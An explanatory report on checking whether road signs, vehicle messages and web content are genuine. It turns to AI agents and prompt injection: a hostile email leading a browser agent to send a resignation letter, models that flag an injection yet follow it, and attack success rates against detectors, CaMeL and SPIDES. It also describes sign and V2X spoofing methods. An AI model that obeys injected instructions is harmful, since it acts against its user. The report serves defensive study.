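The closest parallel came on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, where Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reported that at least 100 stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, described a passenger whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours because the car had stopped on an elevated ring road. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending the stopped robotaxis.

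Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection to Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published 100 days later, reports the lost connection as fact and adds that it triggered a safety routine that stopped each car where it was. Baidu had not published a cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

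If the lost connection was the cause, the Wuhan cars had no help available, while those in San Francisco had too little. In both cities, the cars' fallback was to stop. This is usually tolerable when one car has a fault, but a hundred cars stopping together can close a ring road.

China suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles after the incident (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). By late July it was issuing them again (San Vicente, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*, 2026). A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a driving system to handle the situation with its own onboard software when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

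Robotaxis can also stop together when nothing in the system has broken. According to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, heavy traffic trapped dozens of Waymos in San Francisco after fireworks on 4 July 2026. The cars had gone to the same place at the same time, and some ran out of charge in the jam and needed towing.

Floods are another common cause, but companies can often predict them. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in those cities in May after its cars drove onto flooded roads. Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November, then paused service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* describes one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled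 elsewhere. Withdrawing cars early seems sensible, as long as people have another way to travel.

### Satellite positioning

Ships, aircraft, drones and phones use satellites to find their position. A receiver compares the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites and calculates its position from them. The signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Every receiver in range can then lose its position or get a false one, even though roads and road signs have not changed.

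GPS interference with aircraft has become much more common. The International Air Transport Association and the EU's aviation safety agency announced in June 2025 that aircraft GPS signal losses rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. The figure does not measure accidents, and airliners have other means of navigation.

The United States, the EU, Russia and China each run a global satellite positioning system. Many receivers use several of these systems, so they can keep working if one fails. But all four systems transmit in the same or neighbouring frequency bands, so one jammer may block them all.

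Motion sensors make a more independent backup because they need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and calculate how far the vehicle has moved since its last known position, but small errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the estimate off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. The sensors may be accurate enough to cross a short gap in coverage, but not to navigate through an area where jamming lasts all day.

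A vehicle can correct this drift with an HD map, which is a fairly independent check here. The survey vehicles that made the map also relied on satellite positioning, but they recorded the road on another day, probably without the same interference.

### One vendor's template on many websites

On the web, the shared component is often the software that writes the machine-readable files. Common Crawl sampled llms.txt files and found that Wix, a website builder, had generated 41% of them. Two Wix templates accounted for 30.5% of the sample, so a mistake in both templates would have appeared in about 178,000 files.

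Vendors' choices already spread in this way. The format's specification calls for a short summary at the top of each file, but none of the 73,136 files from the plug-in All in One SEO had one. That omission is probably harmless. Wix puts a line in its files that directs AI agents to an interface they can call, and a wrong address in that line would be worse.

A smaller survey suggests that technical expertise does not prevent this dependence. webhosting.today (2026) examined 110 web-hosting and infrastructure companies with an llms.txt file and found that three plug-ins had generated 28 of the files. AI systems rarely request such files, which currently limits the damage a bad template could do.

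One advantage of concentration is that a vendor can correct a shared template once, whereas thousands of owners who wrote their own files would each have to find the mistake. But concentration also makes errors harder to detect by comparing websites. An AI agent that checks a claim on ten websites learns very little from their agreement if the claim came from the same template on all ten.

### When a backup is not independent

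Redundancy is the usual protection against a single point of failure, and for automated vehicles it often means checking what the camera detects against a map. How much this helps depends on where the map came from.

Suppose a car's camera misreads one speed-limit sign in 100. The sign itself or the vision model causes 60% of these errors, so every car of that type makes the same mistake. Glare and other passing conditions cause the rest. If surveyors made the car's speed-limit map by a separate method with the same error rate, the camera and the map would both be wrong about one sign in 10,000. If the company built the map from the same cars' cameras, both would be wrong about roughly 60 signs in 10,000, and they would usually agree on the wrong limit. Merging reports from many cars removes errors caused by glare but not those that every car makes.

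The map is still useful because it can supply the speed limit when low sun or snow obscures the sign, which are common problems. But agreement between the map and the camera is weak evidence that the sign is genuine, since both may be based on the same false sign.

The Toyota Camry that Sato and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. Its lane-departure warning and its steering used the same lane detector, so the two features were not independent safeguards against a fault in that detector.

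Remote workers are also a backup, and China's draft standard would make cars less dependent on them. Cars that decide alone would still share a point of failure, because the whole fleet runs the same driving software. The November recall that Rivers reported covered Waymo's whole fleet. When remote workers are overloaded, cars are left standing at junctions, but a fault in the shared software could send many cars through a junction at the wrong time.

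## Checking who made a marking and whether it is true

A speed-limit sign can be wrong in several ways. A prankster may have printed it, or someone may have changed the number on a genuine sign. An unaltered sign may be out of date or on the wrong street. The council may also have put up the wrong limit by mistake. Each fault needs a different check, and a sign that passes one check may still fail another.

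| Question | Example of a failure | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who issued it? | A prankster prints a sign | A digital signature |
| Has anyone altered it? | Someone edits the number in a code | A digital signature |
| Is it current and in the right place? | A thief moves a genuine sign | A signed location and dates, compared with the car's position and clock |
| Is it true? | The council signs the wrong limit | Independent evidence |

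### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret number called the private key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If anybody changes a single character of the message, the check fails. ISO/TC 204's *ITS cybersecurity controls*, guidance from the international standards committee for road communications, warns that a person who obtains a device's private key can impersonate the device.

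The car also needs to know whose public key it is using. A certificate links a public key to its owner, such as a road agency, and carries the signature of an organisation that the car already trusts. The organisation at the top of a chain of certificates is called the root.

A valid signature shows which key holder issued a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is right. If a council clerk types 80 instead of 30, the signature will still be valid.

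Signatures can expose forged codes that error correction would accept. In *Reliable Smart Road Signs*, Sayin, Lin and colleagues (2019) studied infrared codes on road signs and pointed out that attackers can change as much of a code as they like, because passers-by cannot see it. Their detector counts the errors it had to correct and raises an alarm with a probability that depends on the count, which makes partial changes risky for an attacker. But an attacker who replaced the whole code with another valid one would still go undetected, unless the code had to include something the attacker could not make, such as a signature.

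### A genuine sign on the wrong street

Suppose a council makes a 30 km/h sign for a street with a school, with a QR code containing the limit and the council's signature. A thief unbolts the sign and puts it up on a main road where the limit is 80. A passing car reads the code and finds the signature valid, because the council did issue the sign and nobody has changed it. The car slows to 30 among traffic moving at 80. The thief could also have used a printed photograph of the code, since a copied signature is as valid as the original.

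*MobilBye* (2019), a study of false signs that misled a commercial driver-assistance camera, proposed adding the sign's coordinates to the digitally signed message. The car would compare them with its own position and reject a sign too far from where it belonged. The study lists false satellite positioning as the remaining weakness, which an attacker could use to make a moved sign appear to be in the right place.

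Coordinates also don't show which way a sign should face. A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting Traffic Pole Attacks for Vehicles* (2023), describes someone turning a pole at a junction so that a sign meant for one road faces drivers on another. The pole has barely moved, and the signature is still valid. In the proposed remedy, each pole has a transmitter with its own identity, and the car looks up which pole governs its lane. That catches the turned sign, but it depends on accurate lane data. With old data, the car could reject a sign that a road crew correctly installed the day before.

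The same problem affects other signed tags. WIoT Group's *Interview with Ashley BURKLE from Identiv AI* describes signatures that the company Tönnjes adds to the data on vehicles' radio tags and barcodes. These signatures let an inspector detect an altered record, but the inspector has to compare the record with the vehicle to notice that a genuine tag is on the wrong vehicle.

An expiry date works well for roadworks. If a crew forgets to remove a temporary sign, cars can ignore it after the signed date, although human drivers will still see it. Choosing a date for permanent signs is harder. A ten-year signature could stay valid for years after the council changes the limit. With a one-year signature, somebody has to renew every code annually, and genuine signs will fail the check wherever renewals are late. A thief could also return an old sign to its former post before the signature expired.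 To detect this, the car would need an up-to-date list of withdrawn signs, and therefore a network connection.

Signing the location, direction and dates leaves two problems besides the council's own mistakes. The car cannot tell from signatures that a sign is missing unless it also has a list of the signs it should expect. And as long as most signs have no signature, cars must obey unsigned ones, so a forger can leave the code off. Another patent application, *Authenticated Traffic Signs* (2022), would have the car act on a sign's radio tag only if it could verify that an authorised body had encoded it. Applying that rule to every sign would stop the forger, but the car would also ignore nearly every sign on today's roads.

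### Certificates for vehicles and roadside equipment

Radio messages are easier to keep current than printed codes because the sender can sign a new one each time. Some vehicles already broadcast their position, speed and heading, and some roadside units broadcast roadworks warnings or traffic-light timings. Engineers call this vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X). Under the European standard, a vehicle sends its position one to ten times a second, according to *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026).

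Sending false messages takes little equipment. Misell (2026) noted in *All Cars Are Broadcasting* that anyone with an ESP32, a cheap hobbyist microcontroller, can send and receive the European messages, which travel as simple Wi-Fi packets. The system therefore relies on certificates to tell authorised senders from everyone else.

A permanent certificate would let anyone with a receiver follow a car around town, so cars switch between many short-lived certificates that do not name them. This protects drivers' privacy but makes it harder to expel a bad sender. Füreder (2025), from the roadside-equipment maker Yunex, listed revoking so many certificates as one of the system's open challenges.

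Europe and the US handle misbehaving vehicles differently. According to Microsec, a certificate vendor, the European system does not revoke individual vehicles' certificates and relies on them expiring quickly. A misbehaving car can therefore remain trusted until its current certificates expire. The US design revokes certificates at every level, which could remove a bad sender sooner, but the revocation lists keep growing and every car needs the latest one.

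They also differ in who decides which roots to trust. In Europe, an authority under the European Commission approves roots and oversees a single trust list (ISO/TC 204, *Interoperability strategies*). The Commission publishes the list on a website labelled as a pilot. North America had no commonly accepted policy when the industry association 5GAA published *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025). Several organisations, including BlackBerry and the US company SCMS Manager, had written their own policies, and a model policy sponsored by the Canadian government had not become law.

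Without a common policy, two cars may get their certificates from providers whose roots don't trust each other. As 5GAA explains, neither car can then trust the other's messages, even though both cars are honest and both signatures are valid. A genuine warning of ice ahead could therefore go unused.

*Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (2026) reports that by March 2026 its team's root certificate had passed interoperability testing and was on both the European list and SCMS Manager's test list. Being on a test list shows that the technology can work together, but it doesn't show that ordinary American cars will accept the certificates. INTEGRITY Security Services, a commercial provider, says that carmakers can use its system for vehicles in Europe, North America and China. That helps a carmaker that sells in all three but doesn't settle which providers should trust one another.

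The signatures will also have to change, because quantum computers could eventually forge the current kind. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* describes a hybrid scheme in which each message carries both a conventional signature and a quantum-resistant one. This lets older and newer vehicles communicate during the transition, but it makes messages longer, and a car in heavy traffic may have to check hundreds of them a second.

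### False messages from authorised senders

The US Department of Transportation describes certificates as proof that a device is "a trusted actor in the system". But a trusted device can have a broken sensor, and its owner or a hacker can make it send false data with a valid signature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) tests its detector on five kinds of misbehaviour from a public dataset: a position that never changes, a position shifted by a fixed amount, random positions, random speeds, and accurate messages sent late. The late messages give positions where the car really was, so they fail only the check of whether a message is current.

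A receiver can catch some false positions by checking them against the radio signal that carried the message. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) proposes a way for cars to weigh one another's reports of road events. The receiver uses the signal to estimate how far away the sender is, then compares that estimate with the distance implied by the position in the message. It drops the report if the two distances differ by more than a set tolerance, or if the stated position is too far away for the signal to have arrived directly.

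A wider tolerance rejects fewer honest reports but lets a sender misstate its distance by more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that errors in the estimated distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. A receiver that tolerates a 20% difference will reject about 5% of honest reports. Raising the tolerance to 30% cuts this to about 0.3%, but a sender that appears to be 200 metres away can then misstate its distance by up to 60 metres. The signal estimate covers only distance, so a sender can also pass by reporting a false position at the same distance in a different direction.

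When a report fails the check, this scheme drops it without penalizing the sender. Lowering the sender's trust score was tried and rejected because random errors in the estimates damaged the scores of honest cars. The check cannot cover forwarded reports, since the receiver has no signal from the car that made the original observation.

Honest cars also make mistakes about events on the road. *IPEK* (2026), another system for judging reports from authorised vehicles, models this by making cars more likely to misperceive events that are farther away. One wrong report of a crash is therefore weak evidence of deceit. Repeated wrong reports from close range are much stronger evidence, but they take time to accumulate, and frequent certificate changes can make them harder to link to one sender. *IPEK* also assumes that the certificate authority and the roadside units are trustworthy and always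 reachable, which would not hold if a power cut or an intruder disabled them.

### Strangers on a public street

Burbano and colleagues used written signs to mislead simulated drones and a small real vehicle. They object that authentication depends on a fixed set of trusted parties. A car on a public street may need to follow a road worker it has never encountered, or a resident waving traffic away from a landslide.

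One reply is that known authorities are responsible for much of what is on the street. Councils put up permanent signs, and police forces and road contractors know who works for them. A contractor could give its crews a transmitter that broadcasts a digitally signed message with the location and hours of the roadworks. Such a message would make the handwritten detour sign in the earlier burst pipe example far more credible.

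A car can use authentication as evidence without ignoring everyone who lacks it. *CATS* (2025), a framework for vehicles that share sensor data, works in a similar way. Each car's certificate, valid for at most 24 hours, includes a measure of how far to trust the car. Receivers keep data from untrusted cars separate and use it only for checking and voting.

A self-driving car could take a short detour based on a marking from an unknown source if the marking fitted the surroundings, but enter the oncoming lane only with a signed message or very strong evidence from the scene. A forger could still cause some needless detours but would find it much harder to cause a head-on crash.

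This is only a partial reply to the objection. In the first minutes after an accident, the person with the most useful information may be a passer-by with no certificate, and the safe response may be unusual. Burbano and colleagues are right that the car must then judge whether an instruction suits the situation. Authentication means fewer cases depend on this judgement, and it helps most with the instructions that would be most dangerous if false.

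### Checking against independent evidence

To judge whether a message is true, a car needs evidence from a different source. If another car reports its position, the camera or radar may be able to confirm that a car is there. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* cites a 2024 study by Farrell and colleagues, which showed that combining sensors in this way makes a vehicle more robust against false position messages. But the check works only within the sensors' range, and the messages are most valuable for vehicles around a corner, where no sensor can detect them.

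*MobilBye* suggested checking road signs against a database built from a navigation app such as Waze. This would catch a fake sign that somebody put up overnight, but it would also flag every genuine new sign until the database was updated. App users could also be an unreliable source, since researchers have filled Waze's map with false events and simulated cars. As with any backup, agreement between the two sources is weak evidence if the same error can affect both.

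A simpler check is to reject implausible values. Portcullis Labs, a security group that fooled a car's camera into recording a false speed limit, discusses rejecting numbers outside a fixed range. It notes that the range would be wrong when a driver entered a country with different limits, and suggests using satellite positioning to adjust it. An attacker can avoid any such filter by choosing a believable number. For example, a filter that would reject a false 130 km/h sign in a village would probably accept a false 50 km/h sign on a road with a limit of 80.

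Physical measurements can provide a check that is harder to avoid. *Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) considers radio links that select their frequency based on reported rainfall, because rain weakens some frequencies more than others. A false report of clear weather can lead a link to select a frequency that fades in the rain. The receiver can detect the false report by comparing the signal's strength with the strength expected in the reported weather.

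The researchers set the alarm to go off for 1% of honest reports. At a rainfall of 10 millimetres an hour, the alarm caught only 19% of false reports. The attacks it missed did less damage, because lighter rain weakens both the evidence of an attack and its harmful effect. With false speed limits, the size of the harm is not linked to how easy the attack is to detect.

When most markings are genuine, even a check with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one sign in 100,000 is false, and a check catches 95% of false signs but wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. Among 100,000 signs, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and will probably catch the one false sign. Fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is correct, so a car that braked hard at every alarm would create far more danger than it prevented. Slowing gently, looking for more evidence and reporting the sign to the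 road agency would do much less harm. Sayin and colleagues account for the consequences of false alarms in the design of their detector for the same reason.

### Secure websites and unknown authors

When a web address begins with https, the browser checks a certificate that links the server's public key to the site's name, and encrypts the connection. According to the banner on the US Department of Transportation's website, the lock symbol means the visitor has safely connected to the .gov site. An eavesdropper cannot read the page in transit or change it unnoticed.

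A secure connection doesn't identify who wrote each sentence on a page. On 4 September 2026, somebody using the name Rontea posted a comment on Schneier on Security about AI agents that trust llms.txt files without checking who wrote them. The secure connection lets an agent verify that the comment came from that site's server, but it doesn't show who Rontea is, whether the site's owner agrees, or whether the comment is correct. The same limits apply to a product review on a well-known shop's site and to an instruction hidden in that review.

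Site owners have no standard way to sign an llms.txt file. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) reports that the format's specification, published in September 2024, has no provisions for signing, authentication or integrity checks. In its survey, none of the 110 hosting and infrastructure companies with an llms.txt file had signed it or published a checksum for it. kiarashplusplus' *Trust & Signatures*, community documentation for another format, LLMFeed, explains how to sign feeds but says signing is not supported for llm.txt files because their layout is too flexible.

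The secure connection already shows which site sent the file, so a signature would mainly help if an intruder or a faulty plug-in changed the file on the server, and then only if the owner kept the private key elsewhere. A signature would not have corrected the files that listed Common Crawl's crawler as unwelcome while robots.txt allowed it, because the owners had published those errors themselves. It also would not have exposed the problem in the genuine documentation that named unclaimed software packages.

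Signed descriptions of agents' tools have similar limits. *Secure Tool Manifest and Digital Signing Solution* (2026) proposes a signed format that lets an agent detect altered descriptions. However, a malicious provider could sign its own description, and the signature would be valid. The paper reports an average verification success rate of 80%. If the failures included genuine descriptions, an agent that required a valid signature would lose access to some legitimate tools.

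An agent can instead compare machine-readable data with the page that visitors see. Google requires structured data to match the visible page. A site owner who breaks this rule can lose the enhanced search listing that structured data makes possible, but Google says the penalty does not affect the page's ordinary ranking. The penalty does not protect an agent that opens the page directly, so the agent would have to make the comparison itself. Forrester points out in *llms.txt* that checking a file against the live site in this way adds to a platform's costs.

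Comparing a page's code with its visible text would catch a price in the structured data that differs from the price on the page, or a payment instruction that appears only in the code. It would also flag honest pages where the owner had updated one price and forgotten the other. But it would miss a false price in both places, which the owner can arrange because they control both. To find out whether a shop charges £20 for a kettle, an agent needs evidence from outside the page, such as the amount shown at the checkout before it pays.

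## Limiting what outside content can make an AI agent do

Some false or hostile content will pass every check of its author and accuracy, so developers also have to decide how much an AI agent can do after reading it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company's software caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes.

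Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the content it reads, screen that content with a detector, or use the surrounding software to restrict the agent's actions. Training and detectors make an attack less likely to succeed, while restrictions limit the damage if one does.

### Training models to ignore embedded instructions

During training, Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages containing prompt injections and rewards it for recognising the injections and refusing to comply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a second model to find injections that work on the company's browser agent, then training the agent on them. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email led the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

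This training cannot guarantee that the next attack will fail, because it does not give the model the separation between commands and data that protects a database. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes this argument for the centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPIDES* that adaptive testing has broken many such probabilistic defences.

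Users lose little when a model is trained to refuse harmful instructions in outside content, because the agent can still read every page and use every tool. The main risk to usefulness is that the model also refuses helpful instructions, such as the instruction for AI readers to fetch an index first, which Saxton found in a software company's documentation.

### How BrowseSafe++ tests detectors

A detector is a program, often a small language model, that reads incoming content and flags likely injections. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a detector in Google's browser that checks each page while the agent plans its next step and can stop that step.

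Detectors are hard to test fairly. If the attacked pages in a test come from different sites than the clean ones, a detector can score well by learning the difference between the sites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections (32,187) come from real websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team kept the injections' wording but rewrote the surrounding pages to remove personal details and real names.

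Each page exists in four formats: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree, and a screenshot. The team checked that the injection was still present in all four, so a difference in scores reflects the format and not missing text. It tested 16 general models and classifiers on 9,175 of the pairs and used the rest to train two small detectors of its own, called BrowseSafe-Guard.

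The table compares BrowseSafe-Guard with two general models, the one with the best overall scores and a more cautious one. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the paper's other scores.

| Detector | Format | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 98% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 94% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% |
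| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Markdown | 77% | 3.8% |

The general models either flagged many clean pages or missed many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard largely avoided this tradeoff and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the leading general models. But it had the advantage of being trained on pages that the team collected and rewrote in the same way as the test pages.

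Every detector in the table probably catches a smaller share of attacks than reported. Nearly all the candidate pages were collected because an existing detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged them. Three language models then voted on which pages contained an injection. Attacks subtle enough to escape all of these checks were therefore left out of the test.

Detectors missed more injections in Markdown than in other formats, even though the Markdown contained all the injected text. The share caught fell by 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that tried to change the agent's role or preferences or lured it with an offer of tools, but by only four points for direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 74% of attacks in its best text format and 88% when a flag in any of the three text formats counted. Checking every format would take more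 computing and produce more false alarms.

The pages cover more than 70 languages, and in 24.4% of the pairs the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. About 91% of the test injections contain English and only 17 contain Japanese, so the overall scores are weak evidence about injections in languages other than English. Khodayari and colleagues' search of the web has the same gap.

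### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the general models a task to do on each attacked page. The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the same page when asked only to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

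These figures include any movement towards the injected instruction, even a change of tone, so they are not rates of completed attacks. The original injections achieved the attacker's whole goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task and could revise the injection after each failure, success rates rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against five other models.

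The team then put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of one of those five, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but an attacker allowed 64 attempts still succeeded in 84% of tasks, down from 94% without the detector. With eight attempts, the rate fell from 79% to 60%. A detector therefore makes an attacker need more attempts, which offers some protection on a site where each failed attempt risks discovery.

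BrowseSafe-Guard also blocked 6.9% of clean pages and lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%. As with checks on road signs, false alarms would greatly outnumber real ones on the open web. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, a million random pages would include about eight with hidden instructions. Even at a stricter setting, which wrongly flagged only 0.83% of clean HTML pages, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise roughly 8,300 false alarms on those pages.

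OpenAI doubts that screening can catch the most developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the stories con artists tell. Catching these attacks requires detecting lies, often without the facts that would expose them.

### Fewer permissions

Restrictions enforced by ordinary software work even when the model has been completely deceived. David C recommends a rule from a social media discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. A stranger who emails a company cannot issue refunds, so under this rule an agent reading that email could not either. According to The Record, the person who devised this kind of fix acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

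Browser makers have tried milder limits. In Parker's account of Chrome, a component that never reads untrusted pages decides which sites are relevant to the user's task. The design lets the agent read from some of those sites and click or type on a smaller group, though the first version kept only one list. An agent comparing recipes could read a food blog and fill a supermarket basket, but not open the user's bank website. A separate model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, not the page, so it is harder to deceive, but it can still misjudge.

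Chrome also asks the user before payments, messages and visits to sensitive sites. If OpenAI's agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. These confirmations help only if people read them, and people who see many harmless requests may start approving all of them.

### Labels that stay with the data

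Site lists are crude because they treat everything on a site alike. Information-flow control, which computer scientists have worked on since the 1970s, instead attaches a label to each piece of data. The label records where the data came from or who may see it, and stays attached when a program copies the data or combines it with something else. Before any sensitive action, the software checks the labels of everything that influenced the action.

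Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich applied this to language models in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. Zverev and colleagues explain that CaMeL builds on a two-model setup. One model plans the agent's actions without ever reading untrusted content, and a second model reads that content but cannot act.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a plumber's phone number in an email and save it as a contact. The planning model writes a short program to open the email, extract the number, and save it. The reading model extracts the number, and the software stores it in a variable labeled as coming from the email. The planning model can refer to the variable but never receives its contents. Before saving the contact, the software checks whether its rules allow data from an email to be used that way. The rules might allow email data in a new contact but not as the account number in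 a bank transfer.

An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the email. But the email can still contain a wrong phone number, which the agent will save as asked.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a conventional sandbox that allows an agent to send email. The sandbox would let a leak through if the message looked plausible, whereas CaMeL can check where the message's contents came from. But CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and the paper finds that some of Python's features make it difficult to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

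### Applying labels to web pages

A browser agent is harder to protect in this way. Email software can identify who sent a message, but a shop's page may combine the shop's own prices, strangers' reviews and an advertisement without marking which is which. A browser agent's tools are also less specific than a tool that only sends email, because the effect of a click depends on the button.

SPIDES, which Zverev's team built with Microsoft, handles pages that mix trusted and untrusted content by asking site owners to label each part and state who may read it. A shop would mark its prices as trusted, its reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The user lists the sites whose owners they trust, and is assumed to have accounts only on those sites. The software treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

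The agent then works through a page in four steps:

1. The software replaces untrusted or private text with placeholders, so the agent sees that a review exists but not what is in it.
2. If the agent needs to use the hidden text, it can pass it to a second model that has no tools. That model's answer is hidden too.
3. If the agent has to see the text to choose its next step, it can reveal it. The whole session then takes on the text's label and keeps it.
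4. Before each action, the software checks the labels of the session and of any data the agent is about to send. It asks the user to approve anything that breaks the rules.

On a trusted site, the agent can click or submit a form without approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced the session or the data. This protects the user's accounts. On an unlisted site, the agent can act without approval if nothing untrusted has influenced it or if the site is allowed to receive the data.

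The software decides who may receive data by keeping only the readers that all the labels share. Suppose the agent has revealed a booking reference with the readers {user, airline} and is about to enter an address with the readers {user, hotel}. Only the user is in both sets, so once untrusted text has influenced the session, neither company's site can receive the data without approval. Before that point, SPIDES lets the agent enter private data on any site, because no attacker could have affected its choice. It therefore doesn't protect users from the model's own mistakes.

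### Booking a hotel from an untrusted page

A user asks an agent to book two nights at a small hotel if it costs at most £120 a night. The hotel's website is not on the user's trusted list, but the user's card details carry a label that allows the agent to send them to that site. The page advertises rooms at £110 and contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger.

Under the SPIDES rules, the agent can open the page freely because only the user's request has influenced the agent so far. Everything on the page is untrusted, so the agent sees placeholders instead of the text. The second model can compare the price with £120, but the agent cannot act on the answer while it is hidden. The agent therefore reveals the text, which makes the session untrusted.

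Suppose the hidden instruction now completely deceives the agent, which then tries to open the user's mailbox. The mail site is on the trusted list, so the software stops and asks the user, who has good reason to refuse. The agent returns to the booking form and enters the card details. The hotel's site is allowed to receive them, so the agent can also click the booking button without asking.

| Possible harm | Result under the SPIDES rules |
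|---|---|
| The agent forwards the user's emails | Stopped unless the user approves |
| The agent sends the card details to a different site | Stopped unless the user approves |
| The agent books a dearer room than the user wanted | Not stopped |
| The real price is £160, not £110 | Not stopped |
| The room in the photographs does not exist | Not stopped |

The label records that the price of £110 came from an untrusted page, but it cannot show whether the hotel will honour it. Booking through a travel site on the trusted list would help a little, because a final click influenced by an untrusted listing would need the user's approval. The user could then notice a wrong total, though probably not a misleading photograph.

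A spending limit would help more here. If the card had a £240 limit, the hotel could not charge the real price of £320, whatever the agent believed. The user could still pay £240 for a room that does not exist. Like the refund cap in OpenAI's comparison, a spending limit caps the loss from a lie without detecting the lie.

### What the guarantee depends on

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In most attacks, they made the worst-case assumption that once hostile text reached a model, the attacker chose what the model did next. Between 57% and 96% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with SPIDES.

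An earlier defence called UCM, which also hides untrusted text, stopped every injected instruction. But it let short answers, such as a number, pass from the hidden text to the agent without a label, so attacks that used false data instead of instructions succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. The test included only six such attacks, so these rates are rough estimates.

The effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. The table combines the paper's results for two groups of tasks.

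| Model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% |
| Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% |
| Opus 5 | 69% | 69% |
| Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% |

Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES partly because SPIDES hid passwords, and Anthropic's safety filters had been blocking tasks that contained them. Computing costs roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task, and the user had to approve an average of 1.84 requests per completed task.

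The researchers assumed that the user always approves harmless requests and always refuses harmful ones. Their result of zero successful attacks therefore depends partly on the user refusing attacks that the software did not stop on its own, and a hurried user would let some of those through.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, which are another machine-readable marking that visitors never see. If a trusted shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES treats them as trusted by default, and an injection in a review can affect the agent as it would without any defence. An intruder who can edit the page's code can also change the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare the work of labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide, but accessibility labels have users who notice when they are wrong.

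SPIDES also identifies readers only by site. It cannot distinguish a private message to a friend from a public post on the same social network, so it could miss some leaks within a site. Its tests covered agents that read pages as text, not from screenshots. Masking can also remove text that a robot needs. Hiding all writing protected a fruit-sorting robot but would have left it unable to read a medicine label.

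### Whether the problem can be eliminated

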